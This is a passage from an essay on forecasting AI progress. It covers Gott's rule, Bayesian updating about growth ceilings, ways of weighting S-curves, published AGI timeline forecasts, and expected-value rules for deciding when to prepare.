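Ord points out that the Lindy effect can apply to quantities other than time, such as the number of people who have bought an album. For AI, we could measure the trend's age by the computation it has used. If this total quadruples every year, it will be 16 times as large in two years, so under the rule the trend has a 1/16 chance of lasting that long. Measuring age by computation instead of time raises the chance of the trend ending within two years from 22% to 94%.

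Gott's own argument gives us a reason to reject this. If a total quadruples every year, three quarters of it was added in the last year. A random unit of computation would therefore probably come from that year, but a random moment in a seven-year trend has only a one in seven chance of falling in it. If we are observing at a random moment, we should count time rather than computation.

Counting doublings gives the same answer as counting years while the pace stays constant. If computation quadruples every year, it doubles 14 times in seven years and four more times in the next two, so the chance is 4/18, again 22%. The answers differ if the pace changes. If computation only doubled each year from now on, the next two years would add two doublings, and the chance would fall to 2/16, or 12.5%. A forecaster who thinks progress comes from computation rather than the passing of time should prefer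 this figure.

The choice of unit usually matters less when we extrapolate a trend than when we predict its end. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts of technology costs based on calendar time with forecasts based on total production. In most cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

We can turn a trend's remaining lifetime into a ceiling if we assume a rate of growth. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a further thousandfold rise would take 5.8 years, and a seven-year-old trend would have a 55% chance of lasting that long. A further millionfold rise would have a 38% chance. These chances are high for such distant levels because the probability of survival, A/(A + t), declines slowly with t. Ord advises caution with the extremes of these distributions because the effect may hold only within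 a limited range.

### When is age good evidence?

Gott tested his rule with a 95% interval, which puts a thing's remaining life between 1/39 of its age and 39 times its age. He applied it to the 44 plays running on and off Broadway on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within their intervals. *Space Longevity* reports a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 world leaders in power on that same day, with one case undecided. For a seven-year-old trend, the interval for remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years.

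These successes don't show that age is informative. In any group of lifetimes, half of all the moments fall in the first half of a life, so the rule's prediction that something will last at least as long again must be right about half the time. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) objects that the rule stops being useful once we know the age of a particular thing. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and the rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it wouldn't, at two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died before doubling their 1999 age.

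Caves concludes that the rule is the best choice only when we can't identify any time scale in the process. A dog's normal lifespan is an obvious time scale. AI progress has several less obvious ones, such as how long it takes to build data centres and chip factories, or how long investors will wait for profits.

Ord explains when something's age helps predict how much longer it will last. The hazard rate is the risk that something will end in the next moment, given that it has lasted until now. A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate, so if we know that rate, the atom's age doesn't help us predict when it will decay. If we don't know the rate, a long life is evidence that it is low. Laplace studied a version of this problem in which we draw balls from an urn of black and white balls, put each one back, and don't know what share are black. If every share is equally likely at first and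 all n draws so far were white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Treating each year of the AI trend as a draw gives an 11% chance that it ends in the next year and a 20% chance that it ends within two, close to Alexander's 22%.

In this case the trend doesn't have to become more robust with age. Ord shows that the effect can persist even if the hazard rate rises over time, as long as it rises no faster than a power of time and we are very uncertain about its size. The effect disappears if the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. This is a worry for AI, because a trend that needs exponentially more money and electricity might face an exponentially rising risk of running short of them.

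The effect also fades if we are sure the hazard is above some minimum. If a trend has at least a 10% risk of ending each year, after 50 years it still has at least a 10% risk of ending in the next year, whereas Gott's rule would give 2%.

Few kinds of evidence can change an estimate based on a trend's age. Another year without a break would lower Alexander's 22% to 20%. A clear break would restart the count, and six months into the new trend, the estimated chance of it ending within two years would be 80%. News about chips, data or training methods would have no effect.

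### Ruling out low ceilings

Caves recommends a different procedure when we know something's age. We start with a prior over possible lifetimes, remove those shorter than the age, and scale up the probabilities of the rest so they add up to 100%. The same procedure works for ceilings, with the level a process has reached in place of its age.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that the ceiling lies between 1 and 1,000,000. She spreads her prior evenly over powers of ten, so a ceiling between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Three of the six powers of ten lie above 1,000, so she gives a ceiling that high a 50% chance. The process has now reached a level of 10, and growth hasn't slowed. She believes growth would visibly slow once the process passed a fifth of its ceiling, so she rules out ceilings below 50. The remaining range, from 50 to 1,000,000, covers about 4.3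 powers of ten, and three of these are above 1,000, so the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 rises to 3/4.3, or about 70%.

If her prior had stopped at 10,000, the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 would have started at 25% and risen to 43%, because the remaining range would cover 2.3 powers of ten. The table shows how the probabilities change if growth continues without a bend.

| Level reached without a bend | Ceilings ruled out | Above 1,000 (prior to 10,000) | Above 1,000 (prior to 1,000,000) | Above 100,000 (prior to 1,000,000) |
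|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | none | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | below 50 | 43% | 70% | 23% |
| 50 | below 250 | 62% | 83% | 28% |
| 100 | below 500 | 77% | 91% | 30% |
| 200 | below 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 33% |

Two forecasters with these different priors would come to agree about ceilings near 1,000, but not about much higher ones. When the level reaches 200, one gives a 33% chance to a ceiling above 100,000 and the other still gives it none. Growth to 200 rules out ceilings below that level but doesn't change the relative odds of the rest. In the wider prior, a ceiling between 10,000 and 1,000,000 was twice as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000, and it remains twice as likely after the growth.

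The top of the range therefore needs a justification. If the prior extended to 10¹², the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 would be 87% at a level of 10, and with no upper limit it would approach 100%. The decision to spread the prior evenly over powers of ten also needs one. Spreading it evenly over the levels themselves would give a 99.9% chance of a ceiling above 1,000 before any data arrived, because almost all the numbers up to a million are above 1,000.

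The assumption about when a bend would show matters less in this example. Some S-curves don't slow until they reach half their ceiling. If the forecaster could see a bend only from that point, growth to 10 would rule out ceilings below 20 instead of below 50, and the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 would fall from 70% to 64%. Noise has a similar effect. If she had a 30% chance of missing a bend that should be visible, ceilings between 10 and 50 would keep a total probability of about 5%, and the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 would be 67%.

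These estimates change if growth continues without slowing, or if a more precise test could detect a smaller bend in the curve. A period when the level doesn't grow doesn't by itself rule out any higher ceiling. A confirmed slowdown would change the estimates most, but how much depends on the shape of the curve.

### What the process runs on

Even rough knowledge of how a process works can be a better guide to how long it will last than its age. In 2008, the Chicago Cubs hadn't won baseball's World Series for 99 years, and Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of waiting at least another 99. Caves pointed out that if each of the 30 major-league clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of such a wait would be 3.5%. The Cubs won in 2016. Caves's model was crude, since clubs aren't equally good, but it used the fact that players and owners change much more often than once a century.

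*Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a blog post that led to the paper by Sandberg and colleagues, notes that a forecaster who knows what would bring growth to zero can sometimes infer the ceiling without knowing the exact form of the damping. In a self-improving AI process, growth might stop because of a shortage of new training problems, computation or reliable feedback.

Suppose a training loop needs all three. The forecaster thinks that the supply of problems would stop progress between 100 and 10,000, computation between 1,000 and 100,000, and the verifier between 100 and 1,000,000. She again spreads her probabilities evenly over powers of ten. The lowest of the three limits is the ceiling, so the ceiling exceeds 1,000 only if all three limits do. The chance of exceeding 1,000 is 1/2 for the problems, 1 for computation and 3/4 for the verifier. If the limits are independent, the chance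 that all three exceed it is the product, about 38%, which is lower than the chance for any single limit. A forecaster who studied only computation would have been certain that the ceiling was above 1,000.

This calculation is only as reliable as the list of limits and the assumption that developers can't get around them. If there were a 50% chance that the model could write its own problems without loss of quality, the probability that the supply of problems holds progress below 1,000 would fall from 50% to 25%, and the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 would rise to 56%. The limits also may not be independent. A more capable model might both write better problems and judge answers better, so the two limits would tend to be high together. In the original example, the chance of a ceiling above 1,000 could then be as high as 50%.

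Growth to a level of 10 doesn't help the forecaster choose among the limits, because none of them is below 100. The useful evidence comes from the inputs. If training on problems written by the model worked as well as training on human ones, she should raise her estimate even if the measured level hadn't changed. If a larger supply of problems stopped helping, she should examine the verifier more closely. Caves makes a related point about lifetimes: we usually learn more from watching a process develop than from a carefully constructed prior.

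Knowing the ceiling also makes it much easier to predict when growth will slow. The blog post recommends drawing a pure exponential first, then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. Suppose a process is at level 10, has a known ceiling of 1,000, and would double every year without limits. A pure exponential would reach 500, half the ceiling, in 5.6 years, and a logistic curve would take 6.6. If slowing starts much earlier, so that growth has already lost a tenth of its initial rate at level 10, the process might take about nine years. Uncertainty about the curve's shape therefore changes the predicted date by about three years, but it can change the estimate of an unknown ceiling more than tenfold.

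### Combining several curves

A slowdown can show how large that second effect is. Suppose that at level 10, the percentage growth rate has fallen to 80% of its initial value. If damping follows the logistic formula, the process is a fifth of the way to its ceiling, so the ceiling is 50. If the rate stays constant until the halfway point and then falls in a straight line to zero, the ceiling is about 17. If damping is proportional to the square root of the level, and so starts early, the ceiling is 250.

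A forecaster who doesn't know which shape of curve is right should give each shape a weight. A good fit to existing data is a poor basis for these weights. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a cutoff year, predicted the later years, and repeated this for every possible cutoff year. One formula, which combined progress over time with progress from production, fitted the earlier data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on the later data that they dropped it from the comparison.

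The weights should therefore come from the latest data, which the forecaster kept out of the fit, because a forecast has to extend beyond its evidence. As a simple rule, she can make each weight proportional to one divided by the squared error. If the typical errors on the later points are 2% for the logistic curve, 3% for the early-damping curve and 4% for the late-damping curve, the weights are 59%, 26% and 15%. She would then give a 26% chance to the early-damping curve's ceiling, near 250, which she would have missed if she had kept only the best curve. She may also want to leave some probability for shapes she hasn't tried. If she reserves a fifth for them, the three weights become 47%, 21% and 12%.

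She shouldn't change the weights much on the basis of a short test. Two curves with different ceilings may predict almost the same values for the next few points, and then one will have the smaller error by chance. Different curves did better on the two training runs that Cheng and colleagues extended.

The curves should also differ in ways that affect the ceiling. The two standard formulas for technology costs, one based on time and the other on total production, both lack a limit. They also tend to be wrong together, so averaging them does little to reduce the error. A useful set for an unknown ceiling would include a curve with early damping, one with late damping and at least one that never levels off.

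### Should the default be an exponential?

Forecasters who have seen no bend in the growth must still choose a curve. Some prefer an exponential because it adds nothing to what they have observed, while others always include a bend because no growth lasts forever. The table shows how much this choice matters for a process at level 10, using a logistic curve wherever there is a ceiling. One doubling time is the time the process would take to double without damping.

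| Doubling times from now | Ceiling 50 | Ceiling 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 33 | 75 | 80 |
| 5 | 44 | 244 | 320 |
| 7 | 48 | 564 | 1,280 |

For the next doubling, the exponential is nearly right if the ceiling is 1,000 and about a fifth too high if it is 50. It also doesn't require guessing the ceiling, which can't be determined from the data. Past forecasts of technology costs also support using the exponential over short periods. In tests by Nagy and colleagues, it was nearly as accurate as the best formula.

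*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested an exponential trend with random shocks on 53 technologies. The trends sometimes broke, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless. By the paper's formula for forecast errors, if the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is five times as large after ten years as after one. An exponential forecast should therefore come with a range that widens quickly.

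These tests are weaker evidence about ceilings than about short-term trends. None of the six formulas that Nagy and colleagues compared had a limit below which costs couldn't fall, so they never tested the exponential against a curve that levels off. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and left out 13, including nuclear power and crude oil, that showed no significant improvement over the whole period. They report that their basic results don't depend on exactly which data they include. But a forecaster can't know in advance which technologies will improve.

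The case for always including a bend is that exponential growth soon leaves the range in which an exponential model works. A model that assumes constant gravity works for a baseball because the ball stays near the ground, where gravity is nearly constant. But a process at 1% of its ceiling would pass that ceiling in fewer than seven doublings if nothing slowed it, which is little more than two years if it doubles every four months. People who see such a curve tend to extend it, and may invest or make policy on that basis even if the forecaster claimed only to describe the next few months. They can then be harmed by wrong assumptions about when growth ends, even though the forecast left that out.

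Putting the bend in the wrong place can mislead a forecaster as much as leaving it out. If a process is at level 10 and its true ceiling is 1,000, a forecaster who assumes it is already halfway to its ceiling will predict about 19 after five doubling times, but the process will reach 244. If it really is halfway, an exponential forecast gives 320, but the process will reach only about 19. Both errors are more than tenfold. Automatically fitted S-curves usually err by bending too early, but this doesn't justify using an exponential without an end date.

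For one or two doublings, an exponential with a realistic margin of error is a good default. Beyond that, a forecaster should replace the single exponential with a set of curves, each weighted by the probability she gives its ceiling. With the wider prior from the updating example, she would give the process a 70% chance of ever passing 1,000, although the exponential would take it there in less than seven doubling times. If measured growth slows by more than the noise can explain, she should stop using the exponential even for the next doubling. If growth continues, she can extend the exponential by another doubling or so, but she should raise her probability of very high ceilings only slightly.

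## How confident should one be that superhuman AI is near?

A 70% chance that a process will ever pass some level is not a forecast for any particular date. Someone who says that superhuman AI is near claims that the ceiling lies above the best human performance, and also that AI will get there soon. The probability of this claim is

P(ceiling above the level) × P(level reached by the date, if the ceiling is above it).

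Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the ceiling in some domain lies above the best human performance. If it does, she thinks AI has a 50% chance of surpassing that performance by 2030. Her overall probability for 2030 should then be 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. If she ignored the ceiling, she would say 50%. The error is larger for later dates. If she is 95% sure that AI would surpass the best humans by 2050 given a high enough ceiling, her overall probability should be about 67%, and it can't exceed 70% for any date.

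An expert who gives a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2030 has probably already allowed for the risk that progress will stall. If so, multiplying her 50% by 70% would count that risk twice.

### A low ceiling also slows the approach

The chance that AI becomes superhuman by a given date also depends on the ceiling. Suppose a process is at level 10, the best humans are at 100, and the process would double its level every year if nothing slowed it. The table gives the forecaster's probability for each of four ceilings and the time a logistic curve with that ceiling would take to reach 100.

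| Ceiling | Probability | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | never |
| 110 | 15% | 6.6 |
| 200 | 15% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 40% | 3.5 |

The chance of a ceiling above 100 is again 70%. But only the process with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 100 within four years, so the chance of superhuman performance by then is 40%. A plain exponential would reach 100 in 3.3 years. If the forecaster estimated speed from the exponential, she would assume that every process with a ceiling above 100 reaches 100 within four years, and would put the chance at 70% instead of 40%.

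If the ceiling is far above the claimed level, its exact height barely affects when AI reaches that level. A ceiling of 1,000 delays arrival at 100 by less than two months compared with no ceiling. Whether intelligence has an ultimate limit is therefore almost irrelevant here, unless that limit might lie near or below human level. Likewise, doubts about one training recipe matter only if developers might not replace it in time.

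Splitting the claim into many more parts is risky, because ten conditions with an 80% chance each multiply to only 11%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies estimates for a series of steps, including cheaper computation and a huge expansion of chip production. A reader objected that these steps are strongly correlated. The authors agreed, and replied that each estimate assumes success in the earlier steps. They gave chip production a 46% chance on that basis and would have given it much less on its own. This is the right method, but it is hard to apply well. Someone who has to imagine several unlikely successes may not raise the later probabilities enough and may overlook routes that skip a step, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

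### Is human level a likely ceiling?

Nicholas Carlini objects to the term "human level" in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), asking "human level at what?" A program can play chess better than anyone alive and be unable to do anything else. Even within chess, beginners and champions differ widely in skill. It would be a coincidence if AI's ceiling fell exactly at the best human performance, unless something tied it to human ability.

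Training on human work might limit AI to human level. Language models first learn by imitating text that people wrote, and a perfect imitator would write only as well as those people. But an imperfect imitator can do better. Carlini cites research in which language models trained on the games of low-skilled chess players then played better than any of those players.

One way this can happen is by averaging out mistakes. Suppose that in a certain position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the rest choose among many other moves, none of them chosen by more than 15% of players. A model that learns these frequencies and always plays the most common move will find the best one every time. It will still go wrong where most players make the same mistake, and it won't learn ideas that none of them had.

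Human feedback may also tie a model's ability to that of humans. If a person judges the model's answers, training can't favour the better of two answers when she can't tell which is better. But this limit depends on what people can recognise, which is often more than they can produce. For example, a mathematician may be able to check a proof that she couldn't have found in a lifetime.

For some tasks, nobody has a clear test of success. The effects of a decision about how to run a school may take ten years to appear, and many other things will influence them. Training on such tasks provides little useful feedback. This is a good argument for a low ceiling, but not for one at human level in particular. People learn from the same poor feedback, and an AI system could stop well below them, or surpass them by learning from far more cases than one person sees.

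Human ability has no special role in the mathematics of learning. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted changed with the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic, and their equation has no term for human performance. AlphaGo Zero kept improving well beyond human level. However, the rules of Go determine who has won, so this shows only that human level needn't be a limit when good feedback is available.

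### The evidence so far, by domain

AI has advanced furthest where a program can check the result. It plays chess and Go far better than any human, although KataGo's losses to a weak adversary show that a program can be superhuman on average and still have serious weaknesses.

Mathematics has changed fastest. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 and is arguably already beyond human level at solving them. He adds that nobody has yet formally validated the most famous result, a claimed solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and that doing so could take several years. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of 68 open Erdős conjectures, but people had solved none of them. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories around the answers, and no proof checker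 can measure how well an AI does that.

In software, AI can sometimes complete much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of 16 hours or more, meaning it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. Its 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If METR's logistic curve held at much higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about four minutes. That figure is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty tasks could account for much of it. People fail too, and METR's human times come only from successful attempts. Still, the model would seem much less capable to an employer who needs work to be right almost every time than to one who can check the output and try again.

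Forecasting real events is a useful intermediate case because the forecasts can be tested clearly, but slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026, AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, but were still far behind its professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which the professionals came out ahead every time, though in one quarter the difference could have been chance. Some papers claim that AI has already matched the best human forecasters, but they mostly test it on questions whose answers are already known, and information about those answers can leak into the test.

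There is less evidence on tasks without an agreed test, because nobody can score them. Even a preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in "research taste", the ability to pick promising research ideas, comes from tasks with verifiable answers.

AI has already produced results in games and formal mathematics that no person had, so a ceiling at human level looks very unlikely in those domains. It remains possible in others. AI has a weaker record on tasks that are hard to check, which could reflect either a low ceiling or slower progress towards a high one. The probability that AI will surpass people in every domain can't be higher than the probability that it will do so in the least promising one.

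### What the forecasts disagree about

The well-known forecast with the most demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed this panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

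The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Multiplying the two factors in the experts' answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI therefore becomes as likely as not in about 2057 rather than 2050. These figures are only approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions.

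In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. That is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group also forecasts when AI will match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, which is closer to superhuman AI.

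Metaculus users forecast when a "general AI" will arrive. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a model car when connected to a suitable robot, and answer at least 90% of a broad set of exam questions correctly.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Middle half of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
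| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | – |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2030 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General AI" | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

Differences in definition explain some of the spread. A company could replace its programmers years before AI could outperform most lawyers and accountants at an affordable price. Metaculus's definition requires physical skill, which the expert panel's doesn't, but it doesn't require the system to beat good professionals. The median forecasts on two other Metaculus questions put the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding these gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the first "general AI". Different people answered these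 questions, and medians don't simply add up, but forecasters may also expect the physical test with the robot and the model car to take longer than superhuman thought.

Disagreement about the ceiling seems to account for less of the gap between the forecasts. The expert panel's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 covers every kind of obstacle, so its probability of a ceiling below AGI is presumably lower. Removing the whole 20% moves the panel's median date for AGI only from about 2057 to 2050, still two decades after the Metaculus date. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 1.7% chance that the date would be after 2199.

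In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple calculation based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. It assumes the speedup has no ceiling. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes these programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup. The speedup minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

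The group's full model includes an S-curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, but the curve is set to level off above 100%. With a lower ceiling, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. The group may well be right about coding, since programs can check much of the work. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, still finds the model overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%. All the August forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out delays caused by regulation.

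The forecasters also disagree about how fast AI will improve on a measure they share, the 80% time horizon. When the expert panel's survey began, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, which would take the 80% horizon to eight hours early in 2027.

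Recent evidence favours the faster view. Todd, who is on the panel himself, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and by September it had reached 94%. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. But the largest misses he describes were on tests that are graded automatically, and the common prediction that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on economic output or employment was correct. Fast progress to AI's current level also doesn't show how much higher the ceiling is.

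Forecasts can also change faster than the evidence about a ceiling is likely to. The Metaculus median for "general AI" was April 2030 in early 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and November 2030 in October 2026. Anyone who quotes one of these dates should also quote the range, which was more than eight years wide even in October.

### The case for wide margins

Disagreement between forecasters shows only part of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

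Carlini argued for such uncertainty in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He wouldn't have been surprised if, within three to five years, language models could do most economically valuable cognitive work better than human experts. He also wouldn't have been surprised if, after five years, they had become cheaper and better without changing the world much. He didn't think either outcome was likely, but he thought it was a mistake to rule either out.

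Carlini argues against confidently predicting a ceiling for language models. Physics explains why we can't reach the moon by building taller and taller towers, but no known law sets a similar limit on these models. Instead, people name a task they think models will never do, and models have often done it soon afterwards. Carlini himself used to be fairly certain that a system trained to predict the next word couldn't write coherently for more than a few paragraphs. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down a specific task now, and to change their mind if a model does it.

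Carlini uses the American space programme to argue against confidently predicting continued growth. NASA's funding rose tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four. An observer in the mid-1960s might reasonably have expected a base on the moon. But within five years, NASA's share of government spending had halved, and it never recovered. Progress in AI has also depended on rapidly growing budgets, so it could slow down for the same reason. He expects something fundamental to get in the way of exponential growth eventually, but says he has no idea what it will be.

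Events since then have ruled out part of his range. He said he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train new models on the outputs of current ones. Researchers have since done this in many ways. AI can't level off at its early-2025 abilities, because it has already passed them. But a plateau at some higher level is still possible, and the absence of a known limit is only weak evidence that none exists.

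A forecaster who knows very little about the ceiling can still be confident that it exceeds a fairly low level, so wide uncertainty doesn't mean giving every claim a 50% chance. In the earlier example with possible ceilings from 50 to 1,000,000, the chance of a ceiling above 100 was 93%, while the chance of one above 100,000 was only 23%.

### When to prepare and when to wait

Whether a 35% chance justifies action depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Preparing for superhuman AI that doesn't arrive wastes the cost of preparing. Failing to prepare for AI that does arrive leads to a loss that preparation would have prevented. Preparing is worthwhile on average if

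probability × loss prevented > cost of preparing.

The table applies this rule to three invented decisions, each with a 35% chance that the relevant superhuman AI arrives in time to matter.

| Decision | Cost of preparing | Loss prevented if AI arrives | Average saving at 35% | Better choice now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank repairs old software that AI could attack | £1 million | £20 million | £7 million | Prepare |
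| A firm redesigns its training for jobs that AI could take over | £8 million | £20 million | £7 million | Don't prepare |
| A power company installs manual backup controls | £8 million | £100 million | £35 million | Prepare |

The bank should act if the probability is above 5%, the power company if it is above 8%, and the firm if it is above 40%. If all three ignored the ceiling and used 50% instead of 35%, only the firm would change its decision. The bank and the power company don't need a good estimate of the ceiling, because they would act on any plausible estimate.

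The firm might do better to wait for evidence. Suppose it will learn within a year whether the ceiling is above human level, and can still prepare in time if it is. There is a 70% chance that the ceiling will prove to be high, in which case the chance of arrival would be 50% and the firm would spend £8 million to save £10 million on average. If the ceiling proved to be low, the firm would spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth £1.4 million on average (0.7 × £2 million), whereas preparing now would lose £1 million on average.

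For the bank, the same delay would save only £0.3 million on average, by avoiding a wasted £1 million in the 30% of cases where the ceiling is low. If waiting raised the chance of an attack before the repairs were finished by more than 1.5 percentage points, the expected loss would outweigh the saving. If the loss would bankrupt the bank, that would be a reason to accept even less risk, because averages are a poor guide when the bank couldn't survive a bad result.

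A year of waiting may not reveal much. Growth that continues without slowing rules out only the lower ceilings, and a real slowdown may come too late to help. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. But it said uncertainty could grow if progress looked slower, because the possible dates would then spread over more years. Waiting makes the most sense when a firm expects a particular result that could change its decision, such as a trial of AI on its own work.

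Some preparations are useful whether the ceiling is high or low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event might not require superhuman AI. The bank's repairs would also protect it against human attackers and the AI systems they already use, so the case for the repairs is stronger than the table shows.

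### What a claim has to specify

All of these calculations require a precise definition of the predicted event. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with only the words "AGI 2027." Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that without a definition, nobody will know how to grade this prediction. The report does grade its past predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten.

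A much clearer prediction on the same list is that an autonomous AI team, setting its own agenda, will beat human-led research on AI models given equal time and computation. It includes a domain, a level to beat, a date and the conditions of the comparison, and lacks only a probability.

A claim can sound precise and still be vague. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a prediction its writer made in January, that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later the prediction seemed plainly wrong, but a closer look made that less clear. Such a prediction should specify in advance how much human help is allowed, and whether a journal has to accept the paper or experts only have to judge it good enough.

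A clear claim therefore states the domain, the level, the date, the conditions and the probability. For example, a forecaster might give a 35% chance that, by the end of 2029, an AI system working without human help will predict the outcomes of 500 new questions more accurately than Metaculus's professional forecasters, provided that no government halts AI training. She should also say that the 35% comes from a 70% chance that the ceiling is high enough and, if it is, a 50% chance that AI reaches that level in time. If a new model then closed half the remaining gap between AI and the professionals within a year, she should raise the 50%. If the gap stopped shrinking for several years while AI kept improving at tasks with faster feedback, she should lower both the 50% and the 70%.
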